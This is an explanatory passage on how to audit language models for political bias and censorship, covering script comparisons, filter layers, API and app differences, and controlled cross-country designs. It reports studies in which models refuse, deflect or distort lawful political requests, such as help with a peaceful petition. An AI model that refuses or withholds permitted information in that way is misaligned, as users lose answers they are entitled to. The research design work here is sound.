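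This is good evidence that the patterns influence what Qwen writes. Whether they are unusual depends on the other four models, and Wu and Che call the finding "panel-relative". They say that a panel with models trained more like Qwen might contain the same patterns, which would then no longer appear in the remainder.

Wu and Che also repeated the procedure with Mistral left out and Qwen included. Mistral's remainder contained its own political patterns, including refusing protest permits in the name of public order and treating surveillance as a response to terrorism. So a French model can also look distinctive on public order when it is left out of the panel. The dictionary reconstructed Mistral much better than Qwen, which suggests that Qwen differs more from the Western models, though not necessarily in its politics.

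The method treats anything that all the panel models share as normal. If the four Western models had the same slant on a foreign war, that slant would be part of the dictionary, and a new model without it would look unusual. If the panel were four Chinese models and the new model were Llama, the same method would look for whatever is peculiar to Llama.

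## How much depends on the language and the version of the product tested?

An auditor can also compare a model with itself by asking it to argue both sides of an issue, then checking where its neutral writing falls between the two. Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues did this with 11 models in 16 languages in *Clash of Languages*, and found that the language of the prompt made more difference than the choice of model.

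### A scale made from the model's own arguments

For every combination of model, language and topic, the researchers asked for ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones. For example, they asked for a news article about climate change "focusing on mitigation, supporting environmental policies". The 14 topics included immigration, religion and public transport. In total, there were 2,464 combinations and about 74,000 passages.

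The researchers converted the passages into numbers, as Zhang and colleagues did with news summaries. For each combination, a simple classifier learned to tell the ten passages in favour from the ten against. It then estimated the probability p that each neutral passage belonged with those in favour, and the passage's score is

score = 2p − 1

A passage that resembles both sides equally scores 0, and one with p = 0.7 scores +0.4. The average score of the ten neutral passages is the model's "neutral point" for that topic and language.

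Amayuelas and colleagues then worked out how much of the variance in the scores came from each source. Systematic variance is the part that depends on the model, the language or the topic.

| Source | Share of all variance | Share of systematic variance |
|---|---|---|
| Language, alone and combined with topic | 7.4% | 62% |
| Topic | 3.1% | 26% |
| Model, alone and in every combination | 1.4% | 12% |
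| Differences within one combination | 88.0% | – |

Language therefore matters about five times as much as the model, but both account for small shares of the total. Most of the language effect depends on the topic. For all 11 models, the neutral passages on public transport were much closer to the case in favour in Chinese than in Portuguese. On most other topics, this gap was smaller or reversed, so an auditor can't correct for language by subtracting a fixed amount.

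The researchers attribute the 88% to prompt wording, because the ten passages in each set came from ten different prompts. When they removed the randomness from five models' choice of words, the share hardly changed. Wording clearly matters a lot, but it probably doesn't explain all of this variance, since effects that a prompt had on all the models account for at most 45% of it. The rest comes from models reacting differently to the same prompt, or from noise in the scoring. Scores for single passages are fairly noisy. Their correlation with human ratings was 0.34, compared with 0.64 between two human raters. Ten prompts gave reliable results for a language and topic averaged over all the models, but not for one model in one language on one topic.

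Translation is another possible source of error. Claude Opus 4.7 translated each phrase once, and every model received the same translation, so a bad translation would look like an effect of language shared by all the models. For example, the models had to argue for and against "algorithmic governance" under the topic of AI regulation. The phrase can mean governing algorithms or governing by algorithm, and a translator may have to choose between them. To see how much wording matters, the researchers compared synonyms within a language. Changing the synonym moved the neutral point by 0.16, changing the language by 0.28 and changing the model by 0.09. Wording could explain a good part of the language effect, though probably not all of it.

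### What a model's own scale can't show

The main advantage of this reference point is that researchers don't have to choose a political centre for Thailand or Brazil. They also don't have to decide which side is left-wing, because swapping the two sides only reverses the signs.

The disadvantage is that the scale depends on the model. Suppose we could score every passage on an outside scale from 0 (against) to 100 (in favour). One model's case in favour scores 90, its case against scores 10 and its neutral text scores 50. Another model's case in favour also scores 90, but its case against is so mild that it scores 50, and its neutral text scores 70. Each model's neutral text is halfway between its own two cases, so both look neutral, although the second model's text is 20 points more in favour.

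The study's other results suggest that this happens. Gemini 3 Flash graded 12,318 pairs of opposing passages for even-handedness and rated 14.5% of them uneven. In those pairs, the side in favour was treated better 11.5 times as often as the side against. The models also hedged more when arguing against a position, in all 16 languages. The 14.5% figure is uncertain because a second grader rated only about 3% of pairs uneven, but both graders found that the side in favour was treated better more often.

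Differences in scales and topics may explain why the model's identity accounts for a small share of the variation here but over 90% in the measurements Barmettler cited. Those measurements placed every model on one fixed scale, while this study gives each model a new scale for every language and topic. This study's 14 topics are also general policy areas, not subjects that a particular government restricts. When Pan and Xu asked about such restricted subjects, the model's origin mattered much more than the language.

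### One sentence in two scripts

Waight and colleagues compared Chinese prompts with English ones, which changed the grammar and vocabulary as well as the language. In 2024, Ahmed and Knockel's *The Impact of Online Censorship on LLMs* proposed avoiding most of these differences by asking each question in both Simplified Chinese characters, the usual script in mainland China, and Traditional characters, used mainly in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The sentence stays the same, but computers store the two scripts as different characters, so a model can link each script to the kind of text in which it usually appeared. If mainland censorship shaped the training text, answers to Simplified prompts should show more of its influence.

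Ahmed and Knockel also searched Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages that developers use for training, and found pages from 325 of 326 websites known to follow China's censorship rules. Their first comparisons used only a few sample prompts. In the full 2025 study, *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt asked seven Western models to "tell me about" 1,147 sensitive subjects, including censored keywords and political prisoners, and 491 random nouns as a control. For example, ChatGPT's answer about the Uyghurs in Simplified Chinese covered their language, music and festivals and ended with a mention of tense relations with the Han, while its answer in Traditional Chinese described camps, surveillance and genocide.

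To score thousands of such answers, the researchers trained a classifier on articles from Baidu Baike, a censored mainland encyclopedia, and from Chinese Wikipedia, which China blocks. When they tested it on news, it labelled 93% of 3,007 state media articles as censored and 87% of 2,032 articles from the Chinese edition of the New York Times as uncensored, an overall accuracy of 91%.

This shows that the classifier can tell the two kinds of publisher apart, which is not quite the same as detecting censorship, because state media and the New York Times also differ in subject matter and house style. The researchers converted all the answers to Simplified characters before scoring them, but conversion can leave regional vocabulary in place, just as changing "colour" to "color" in a British text leaves the word "lift" unchanged.

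The researchers report evidence of censorship bias in every model they tested. They used four measures, though, and the results were mixed:

- On refusals, they counted a difference in either direction as possible evidence. With Chinese prompts, the models actually refused more often in Traditional (9,835 times) than in Simplified (7,850).
- Answers to Traditional prompts were significantly more opinionated for four of the seven models.
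- The classifier labelled significantly more Simplified answers as censored for four models. For the two Claude models, it labelled almost no Simplified answers as censored but a substantial share of the Traditional ones.
- Sensitive subjects had stronger links to opinionated adjectives in Traditional for three models.

We can apply a stricter test by leaving out refusals and any result that also appeared for the random nouns. With Chinese prompts, evidence remains for five of the seven models, all except Llama 3.2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This test is rough, because an effect could appear for random nouns and still be larger for sensitive subjects.

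Other differences between the scripts could also produce these results. *Characterizing Bias* (2025) found that most models handle regional terms better in Simplified, and suggests this is partly because the training text contains too few Traditional terms. The random nouns help control for general differences like this one. They help less if a model infers from the script that the user comes from the mainland and adapts its political answers, since an ordinary noun gives it no reason to do so. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested models on Taiwan's sovereignty using only Traditional characters, acknowledges that the script may signal the user's origin.

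### The layers of a chatbot

Ahmed and colleagues left out Chinese models because they wanted to study the effects of censored training text separately from those of deliberate restrictions. In a finished product, post-training, the system prompt and filters can each add restrictions. Post-training changes the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. An input filter can block the question, and an output filter can delete the answer while the user is reading it. If the app searches the web, the results can also be one-sided, or the app can stop answering after retrieving them.

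Which layers an auditor tests depends on how they access the model. They can download the weights of some models and run them on their own computers. They can also use an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to a model, or the public app or website.

| Layer | Downloaded model | API | App or website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and post-training | Active | Active | Active |
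| System prompt | The auditor's, if any | The auditor's, plus any from the host | The company's |
| Input and output filters | None | Depends on the host | Often active |
| Web search | None | Optional | Often on |

### Which layers do Chinese services use?

Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues examined five Chinese chat websites in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (NDSS 2026). In March 2025 they asked 80 sensitive questions in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, five times each, with web search available. They also decrypted the traffic between their browser and the companies' servers to see answers that the websites had deleted.

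| Service | Questions blocked at least once, out of 240 | Most common type of block |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 (78%) | Output (79% of blocks) |
| Kimi | 117 (49%) | Output (53%) |
| DeepSeek | 88 (37%) | Output (62%) |
| Qwen | 62 (26%) | Input (74%) |
| Doubao | 14 (6%) | Input (89%) |

Input filters were very consistent. Four of the services blocked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" every time in both Chinese scripts. Output filters were much less predictable because they react to what the model happens to write. The researchers found 349 cases in which a service blocked its answer to a question at least once, but only 29 in which it did so all five times. If a filter deletes 30% of the answers to a question, an auditor who asks once has a 70% chance of missing the filter. Asking five times reduces that chance to 0.7⁵, or 17%.

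Repeating the tests also raises the number of questions blocked at least once. DeepSeek blocked 37% of the questions at least once, but about 19% of the individual requests. An auditor should say which figure they are reporting.

The traffic also casts doubt on Noels and colleagues' rule of thumb that canned texts come from a filter and varied refusals come from training. DeepSeek's model itself wrote the same two-sentence apology 36 times, word for word, without any filter being triggered. A user who saw only the screen could easily mistake this apology for a filter's message.

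Web search also made a large difference. Among questions that passed DeepSeek's input filter, the service answered 88% when it didn't search but only 22% when it did. The search may have brought in material that triggered the output filter, or DeepSeek may have searched more often for sensitive questions. Either way, an auditor who turns search off may see less blocking than ordinary users do.

Doubao's low figure doesn't rule out soft censorship, since the study mainly counted open blocking. For example, when asked why China had dismissed its foreign minister, Qin Gang, Qwen replied in one of five runs that he had not been dismissed and that this was a normal rotation. In the other four, it gave the official explanation and mentioned reports of an affair.

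### Restriction inside a downloaded model

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) showed in *R1dacted* that DeepSeek-R1's restrictions don't depend on the app, because they persist when people run the downloaded weights themselves. They collected 10,030 English prompts about China that R1 refused or answered with official-sounding text, after removing prompts that any of three American models flagged as unsafe. About 97% of R1's restricted responses were official-sounding answers rather than refusals.

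R1 restricted 100% of the English prompts because the researchers kept only prompts that triggered a restriction. The lower rates for translations into Chinese (99.6%), Korean (81%) and Farsi (61%) therefore don't show that R1 is strictest in English. A better estimate comes from 2,880 new questions on 96 sensitive subjects. R1 restricted every answer on 66 subjects and two-thirds of answers on the Great Leap Forward, the least restricted subject.

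DeepSeek-V3, the general model that contributed to R1's training, restricted only 13% of the original prompts. Six smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output restricted less than 1%. The selection of prompts exaggerates these gaps, but they are large enough that anyone making a claim about "DeepSeek" needs to name the model.

Researchers can study R1 this closely because DeepSeek published its weights. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) notes that when a company keeps the weights private, outsiders can't distinguish the model's own behaviour from the effects of the filters.

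### Does an API test describe the app?

Many audits use an API because it is fast and easy to automate. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the website. Across nine tests, accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, and the ranking of the seven systems often changed. On a test of social bias, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower on the website (90.8% to 93.9%). Even a claim about the difference between two models can therefore reverse when the auditor switches between the API and the website.

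When Wang and colleagues added approximate copies of the websites' system prompts to the API requests for five systems, the average gap fell only from 6.5 points to 6.4. None of the nine tests measured political slant or censorship. The researchers also couldn't confirm that the API and the website ran exactly the same model, though the difference affects users whatever its cause.

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* tested DeepSeek's API in place of its chatbot after informal checks suggested that the two behaved alike. Ablove and colleagues found blocking on DeepSeek's website, which is a good reason to compare the two more carefully. An auditor should also record the date of each test because, as *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) warns, companies often update models without announcing it.

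Testing a downloaded model shows what the developer built into the weights, testing an API shows what other companies get when they build on the model, and testing an app shows what the public sees. DeepSeek's website deleted the model's answer to "Who is the leader of China?" in at least four of five runs in each language. Because the model had written an answer, a test of the weights alone might have found no restriction on this question.

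### Questions about Estonia, answers about China

*Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), by the Bratislava research institute CEIAS, tested whether restrictions designed for questions about China also affect answers about other countries. In April 2026, CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 36 countries and Taiwan, on subjects from food to human rights. Claude scored each answer from 0, if any mention of China was relevant, to 3, if China's official rhetoric had almost replaced discussion of the country in question.

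Excluding questions about Taiwan, the English test produced 5,760 answers, of which 551 (about 10%) scored 2 or 3. Questions about food, geography and most economic subjects did not produce these scores, but questions about political opposition, human rights and foreign policy often did. For example, when asked how Australia views the international order, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 gave an answer that soon turned to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. CEIAS found that the scores depended on the subject of the question, not on the country's relationship with China.

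The same questions in Mandarin produced many more of these answers. The table gives the share of answers that scored 2 or 3 on the ten most sensitive subjects:

| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |

GLM-5 did best in English, but Qwen did best by far in Mandarin, so choosing a model from an audit in one language would have meant choosing the wrong one for users of the other. Qwen's good result doesn't extend to questions about Taiwan, which CEIAS analysed separately. 97.5% of Qwen's answers about Taiwan scored 2 or 3, including one about the national cuisine that began by calling Taiwan an inalienable part of China.

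The scoring doesn't require a political centre, because it only measures whether China has displaced the country in the question. But CEIAS tested no models from outside China, so we don't know how often Claude would have flagged their answers. CEIAS also asked each question only once per language and didn't score the answers for accuracy.

CEIAS attributes the pattern to China's AI rules, which require companies to keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords, and suspects that certain words trigger the official language. This is plausible, but the experiment can't show whether the effect comes from the models' weights or from how the models were hosted. CEIAS reached them through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various hosting companies, which may add their own system prompts or run modified versions. Repeating the questions on downloaded copies would show how much of the effect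 is in the weights.

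## What would a defensible comparison of information control require?

CEIAS tested only Chinese models, and Pan and Xu tested models from two countries on topics from only one. A fair comparison requires asking every model about every country's sensitive topics and about ordinary ones. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this design in some respects, and its results show why each part is needed.

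### State the claim first

An auditor should begin by writing down the sentence that the results are meant to support, because different sentences need different evidence.

| Claim | Type | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| "A's model is more restricted on A's sensitive topics than B's model is on B's" | Difference, about output | Lists for both countries, and control topics |
| "A's model refuses too often" | Level, about output | A defended standard for how often a model may refuse |
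| "A's government made the model refuse" | Cause | Laws, orders or company records, as well as the answers |

Liu and colleagues say that comparing Chinese with American models can't isolate the effect of regulation, because the models also differ in their training text, design and developers' choices.

### One rule for every country's list

The auditor should choose each country's sensitive topics by the same rule, preferably from records that someone else keeps. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) applied a rule to China only. GPT-5.2 wrote its questions, with instructions to cover 12 subjects, such as Falun Gong and Xinjiang, and to pick aspects "likely censored in China". That is sensible for a study of how to extract knowledge that a censored model conceals, but it would be unfair as a comparison between countries because nobody looked for questions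 that an American model might avoid.

Pan and Xu's rule is easier to apply to other countries. An auditor could take web pages that a country's authorities had ordered offline and events in Human Rights Watch's reports on that country, over the same years. But information control also includes restrictions that a company chooses itself, so the auditor needs a second rule for those, such as taking every political subject that a developer's published policies restrict.

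*Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (Yu, Knox and Wang, 2026) uses an American list built from outside records. The list contains 200 books that, according to the American Library Association, people had formally asked American schools or libraries to remove or restrict. The controls are 200 books of similar genres and periods with no record of such a request.

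Control topics should resemble the sensitive ones in everything except the restriction. If the sensitive list includes an imprisoned journalist, a good control is a journalist of similar fame whom no government has pursued. Otherwise a model may do worse on the sensitive list only because those subjects are more obscure.

### Cross every model with every list

Suppose models from countries A and B answer questions from both lists and a set of control questions, and refuse at these invented rates:

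| | A's list | B's list | Control topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 8% | 4% |
| Model B | 3% | 12% | 2% |

The home-topic effect is the extra restriction that a model shows on its own country's topics:

effect for A = (A's refusals on A's list − A's refusals on controls) − (B's refusals on A's list − B's refusals on controls)

Subtracting the controls removes each model's general tendency to refuse. Subtracting model B's result removes whatever makes A's list difficult for any model, such as questions about violence. With these rates,

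effect for A = (40 − 4) − (3 − 2) = 35 points

effect for B = (12 − 2) − (8 − 4) = 6 points

An audit that used only the list of topics from model A's country would correctly report that model A refuses 40% of prompts and model B refuses 3%. But it would miss that model B refuses six times as often on its own country's topics as on ordinary ones.

The smaller effect is also hard to measure. With 200 questions in each list and independent answers, the margin of error for B is about 7 points, so a 6-point effect could be due to chance. Reducing the margin to 3 points requires about 1,000 questions per list.

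The choice of controls matters in a less obvious way. If we add the two effects, the control rates cancel:

effect for A + effect for B = (40 − 3) + (12 − 8) = 41

So the controls can't change the total, but they determine how much of it is attributed to each model. If the auditor had picked controls that model A refuses 14% of the time, perhaps because they touch on medicine and its developer is cautious about medical advice, the effects would be 25 points for A and 16 for B instead of 35 and 6. An auditor comparing A with B should therefore try several sets of controls.

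A model can restrict information and still show an effect of zero. If both models refused 40% of A's list and few controls, the effect for A would be close to zero, even though users of either model would often be refused answers on those topics. The auditor should publish the refusal rates along with the effects.

### What happened when researchers subtracted

Liu and colleagues applied the same kind of formula to four Chinese and four American models. They compared refusals of 58 political requests, such as requests for help rigging elections or censoring the press, with refusals of 58 non-political harmful requests of similar severity. The refusal rate on political requests minus the rate on the controls was 18.4 points higher for the Chinese models than for the American ones.

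With only eight models, the difference could easily be due to chance. In a permutation test, 17 of the 70 ways to divide the models into two groups of four give a difference at least that large (p = 0.243). Without GPT-4o and Gemini, the difference is −0.9 points.

The other experiment gave a much clearer result. It used lawful, peaceful requests, such as one for help with a petition, and changed only the cities and the name of the government. In English, the Chinese models refused 86% of the requests about China and 24% of those about a foreign democracy. The American models refused 23% and 0%, respectively.

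If we treat the foreign versions as the controls, the home-topic effect for the Chinese models is (86 − 24) − (23 − 0) = 39 points. The 62-point gap within the Chinese models is real, but American models, which presumably aren't under orders from the Chinese government, show a gap of 23 points, more than a third as large. Some of the American models' refusals may reflect concern for users in China or the influence of Chinese text. If so, subtracting them removes part of the Chinese state's influence from the estimate, which is another reason to report both figures.

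The foreign places included American cities, and the American models refused none of those requests. This is some evidence against a home-topic effect for the American models, but only for petitions, protests and similar activities. It doesn't cover subjects that American companies tend to avoid.

### Are the lists equally sensitive?

Using the same rule doesn't guarantee equally sensitive lists. The six models Yu and colleagues tested, four American and two Chinese, refused only 30 of 40,800 requests about books, or 0.07%. Comparing this list with Pan and Xu's would make American models look almost unrestricted at home. But a parent's complaint to a school library is a much weaker restriction than a government block, and anyone can still buy the book.

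One remedy is to sort every topic by the strength of the restriction outside AI, and compare like with like:

- people have gone to prison for discussing it
- a government has ordered its removal or blocked it
- a school, library or company has restricted it without an order

Some countries will have no topics in the top group. The auditor should leave that cell empty instead of moving milder topics up to fill it. Annotators could also rate how sensitive each topic is in their own country. They may use the scale differently from one another, a problem V-Dem addresses with anchoring vignettes.

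Changing only the country's name, as Liu and colleagues did, avoids the need to match two lists. *Poli-Bias* (2026) similarly swaps the countries in 61 scenario templates about international conflicts while keeping the stated facts and legal assumptions the same. But requests with identical wording can still fail to be equivalent. One of Liu and colleagues' topics is campaign-finance rules, set in Ottawa and Calgary in one version and in Dalian and Xiamen in another. Canadians argue about campaign finance, but China has no competitive national elections. Changing the country's name also can't test knowledge of real events such as the Tiananmen killings, which have no Canadian equivalent. A good audit would use both name swaps and matched lists.

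### Hate speech, defamation and other legal limits

Many democracies also restrict speech by law. Germany, for example, makes it a crime to deny the Holocaust. If an auditor counts a refusal to write a denial as information control, German models may look restricted because they comply with a law that many people support. But if the auditor excludes every topic that a law restricts, they will remove most of the topics on the list for China, because Chinese law restricts those too.

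A comparison is easier to defend if it separates requests for information from requests to produce a forbidden statement. A model that refuses to write Holocaust denial can still explain what deniers claim and why historians reject those claims, whereas a model that won't explain what happened in Tiananmen Square is withholding the information itself. Similarly, a comparison can distinguish repeating a defamatory rumour about a politician from reporting the politician's conviction in court.

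For the remaining cases, the auditor needs one legal test for all countries. The human rights treaty that the Oversight Board used is a candidate, because it allows restrictions that are set out in law and necessary, for instance to protect other people's reputations. Lawyers will disagree about how the treaty applies to some requests, so the auditor can label these in advance and report the results with and without them.

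### Scoring what the answer leaves out

Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models often deflect political requests in Chinese, for example by directing the user to official channels instead of helping. Such replies made up 23% of their political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. When the researchers counted only outright refusals, the gap between requests about China and requests about foreign countries was 62 points in English but only about 20 in Chinese. Counting deflections as failures to help widened the gap, but it was still smaller in Chinese than in English.

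A count of refusals also misses warnings. The models in Yu and colleagues' study added warnings to answers about challenged books 8 to 15 percentage points more often than to answers about the controls. The difference may just reflect the books' content, since the researchers estimate that about 65% of the challenged books contain sexual content, compared with about 5% of the controls. The two Chinese models fell within the same range, so the crossed formula would show little sign of a home-topic effect for the American models.

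To score omission, an auditor can write a list of key facts for each question before collecting any answers. The amount of information that reaches the user is then

information delivered = (1 − refusal rate) × share of key facts in the answers

Suppose one model refuses 20% of questions and includes 90% of the key facts in its other answers. It delivers 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the key facts. A second model never refuses but delivers only 70% of them. The first model looks far more restrictive by refusal rate, yet it gives users slightly more of the key facts. The home-topic formula also works with this measure if we replace each refusal rate with the share of key facts that didn't reach the user.

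Control topics are especially useful here because subtracting a model's omission rate on them adjusts for a general tendency to write less. Noels and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't adjust for answer length, and that three models with high omission rates, from Baidu, Yandex and Anthropic, also gave shorter answers on average.

The list of facts is itself a reference point, so annotators from several countries should write it, with a source for each fact. They will sometimes disagree about whether a fact belongs, and recording who disagreed lets the auditor recalculate the score without the disputed facts. Annotators who live under a restrictive government may not be free to say what they think. Emigrants can speak freely but may not be typical of the country they left.

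### Does a question mean the same in both languages?

Measurement invariance means that a test measures the same thing in the same way in different groups, so that equal scores represent equal amounts of whatever it measures. Psychologists distinguish several levels of it, and the two that matter most here are metric and scalar invariance. Two thermometers have metric invariance if their degrees are the same size, even if one always reads three degrees too high. Each will measure a rise in temperature correctly, but we can't put one in each of two rooms and tell which room is warmer. If the thermometers also agree on zero, they have scalar invariance, and we can compare the rooms.

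*Cross-Cultural Analysis of Volition*, a psychological study in Germany, New Zealand and Bangladesh, says that for questionnaires, metric invariance is enough for comparing relationships or difference scores between countries, but scalar invariance is preferable for comparing averages. Scalar invariance is hard to achieve even with a short, well-known questionnaire. *Life satisfaction around the world* tested the same life-satisfaction scale in more than one language within each of six countries, including Canada, China and India, and didn't fully achieve scalar invariance in any of them.

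An auditor should be wary of comparing refusal rates in Chinese and English directly. It is safer to first subtract the refusal rate on control questions within each language, which removes any shift that affects all questions in that language equally.

Subtraction doesn't remove a shift that affects only some questions. This is called differential item functioning (DIF), which means that people or models with the same overall tendency respond differently to a particular question depending on their group or language. A simple formula for refusals shows how it works:

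P(refusal) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − θ))

Here θ is the model's general readiness to refuse, and b is higher for questions the model is less likely to refuse. Suppose θ is 0 and a typical question has a b of 2.2 in English and 1.4 in Chinese. Its refusal rate rises from 10% in English to 20% in Chinese, which is a general effect of the language. If another question has a b of 2.2 in English but −0.4 in Chinese, its refusal rate rises from 10% to 60%. Its b falls by 2.6, compared with 0.8 for the typical question, and the difference of 1.8 is DIF.

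The mismatched wording in some of Pan and Xu's questions, including some of the 30 less sensitive ones that serve as controls, could have this effect. One asks about "Taiwan" in English and about the "Republic of China", the official name of Taiwan's state, in Chinese. Another uses "the Great Chinese Famine" in English and the milder phrase "three years of difficulty" in Chinese. Such differences could shift the baseline as well as the results for the sensitive list.

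DIF is common even in tests with no political content, and political questions are unlikely to translate better than mathematics questions. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave about 100 fairly small language models translated versions of a mathematics test and a general knowledge test. They used the questions whose difficulty ranking changed least between languages as anchors to adjust for each language's overall difficulty. Of the remaining questions, 48% in the mathematics test and 32% in the knowledge test were significantly harder or easier than in English. The chance of a correct answer shifted by about 22 percentage points on average.

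Dhar and colleagues suggest retranslating or removing questions whose results shift between languages. An audit of information control should not remove them automatically, because a filter triggered by Chinese keywords also causes such shifts, and removing the questions would delete the evidence of it. The auditor should instead check which models shift. If every model refuses a question more often in Chinese, the translation is the likely cause, and a bilingual annotator should check it. If only the Chinese models do, restriction is more likely.

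The auditor should also compare individual topics, even when a model's overall refusal rates match. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, DeepSeek's overall refusal rates were almost the same in English (2.5%) and Chinese (2.7%). But among the Chinese topics, it refused questions about free speech and liberalism more often in English, and questions about the persecution of intellectuals more often in Chinese.

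### Show the results of every reasonable choice

By this stage the auditor has made many choices that another careful person could have made differently. Specification curve analysis is a way of showing how much they matter. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, describe three steps:

1. List every combination of choices that is justified, statistically valid and not a near copy of another.
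2. Calculate the result for each combination and plot the results from lowest to highest, with the choices behind each one marked underneath.
3. Test whether the whole set of results could have arisen by chance.

They tried this on a published claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people because the public takes them less seriously. They identified five choices, such as which storms to leave out and how to measure the femininity of a name, which produced 1,728 reasonable analyses. The estimates ranged from one fewer death to 12 more. Most had the predicted sign, but only 37 of those were statistically significant. For the test in the third step, they shuffled the names among the hurricanes many times and repeated all the analyses, to see what the curve looks like when names have no effect.

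An audit of information control might have two rules for choosing topics, two sets of controls, three measures (refusals, refusals plus deflections, and missing facts), three graders, two languages, and the option to include or exclude requests near legal limits. Combining these choices gives 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 144 home-topic effects for each model. If 140 of them are above 20 points, no single choice explains the result. If the effect appears only with one grader, readers can see that. To test the result, the auditor would shuffle the countries of origin among the models.

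However, the share of results that favour one country doesn't settle the comparison, because an auditor could raise it by adding ten similar control sets that all favour that country. All 144 results could also share an error, for example if both rules for choosing topics missed what American companies restrict. Simonsohn and colleagues accept that researchers will still disagree about which analyses are valid. The curve shows whether two researchers disagree about that or merely reported different results from the same set of analyses.

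### Choices to fix in advance

Preregistration means publishing the plan before collecting the data. It matters because people tend to make the choices that suit them, and AI systems apparently do too. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents with opposing personas produced 4,392 analyses of one survey dataset on immigration and welfare, and their choices were not random. An auditor can preregister the whole curve, along with the topic lists, key facts and scoring rules. This commits the auditor to reporting all the results without choosing one analysis in advance.

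The graders should come from several developers in more than one country. *Poli-Bias* used only Claude and acknowledges the usual limits of using a language model as a judge. Liu and colleagues compared the verdicts of two AI reviewers with those of human coders on 480 responses and found very high agreement (a kappa of 0.94). But refusals are much easier to identify than important omissions, so an audit that scores omissions needs its own human check.

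The plan should also name the exact model version, the dates of the tests, and whether the auditor tests downloaded weights, an API or an app. If a company updates its model during testing, a difference between the first list and the last may come from the update. Mixing all the lists together and asking the questions in random order prevents this.

### When is a gap censorship?

A home-topic effect of 35 points shows that model A is more restricted on its home topics. Before calling this state censorship, the auditor needs evidence of what the state did, such as a law that names the topics, an order to the company, or an admission by the company. A change in the answers just after a new rule took effect would be stronger evidence if models from other countries didn't change at the same time. Without such evidence, it is more accurate to call the result a restriction of unknown cause.

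Critics of symmetrical lists would say this design creates a false equivalence. China's rules require companies to restrict political content, while no comparable American law requires AI companies to avoid particular historical events. Readers who see a chart with 35 points for one country and 6 for another might conclude that both governments do the same thing to different degrees.

This objection is right about how people would read the chart, but using only China's list would invite the opposite objection, that the list assumes its conclusion. An auditor who looks for restriction in only one country can't find it in another, and readers who distrust the auditor will have a good reason to dismiss even a true result.

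Reporting the amount, cause and severity of a restriction separately deals with part of each objection. In the invented example, the report might look like this:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | 35 points | 6 points |
| Cause | A published law requires companies to block these topics | Company policy, with no known government request |
| Severity | Killings by the security forces, which local media can't report | Candidates' voting records, which any search engine will find |

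Reporting the amount addresses the objection that the comparison assumes its conclusion, since both models were tested on both lists and either could have done badly. Reporting the cause addresses much of the objection about false equivalence, because that row shows that the two governments acted differently. Severity covers what the user loses, which depends on how important the information is and whether it is available elsewhere. A voluntary restriction can be more severe than one imposed by a government. If a company with a billion users decides on its own to stop its chatbot from discussing an election, it may keep more people from learning something than a government that censors a chatbot few people use.

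Some disagreement will remain, because people who think state compulsion is wrong in itself will care most about the cause, while people who care about what users can find out will look at the amount and severity. This doesn't affect the ranking in the example, because model A is worse in every row. If model A had the larger effect but model B's restriction came from a government order, any single ranking would depend on how much weight the auditor gave each row, and the auditor would do better to publish the rows without a ranking.
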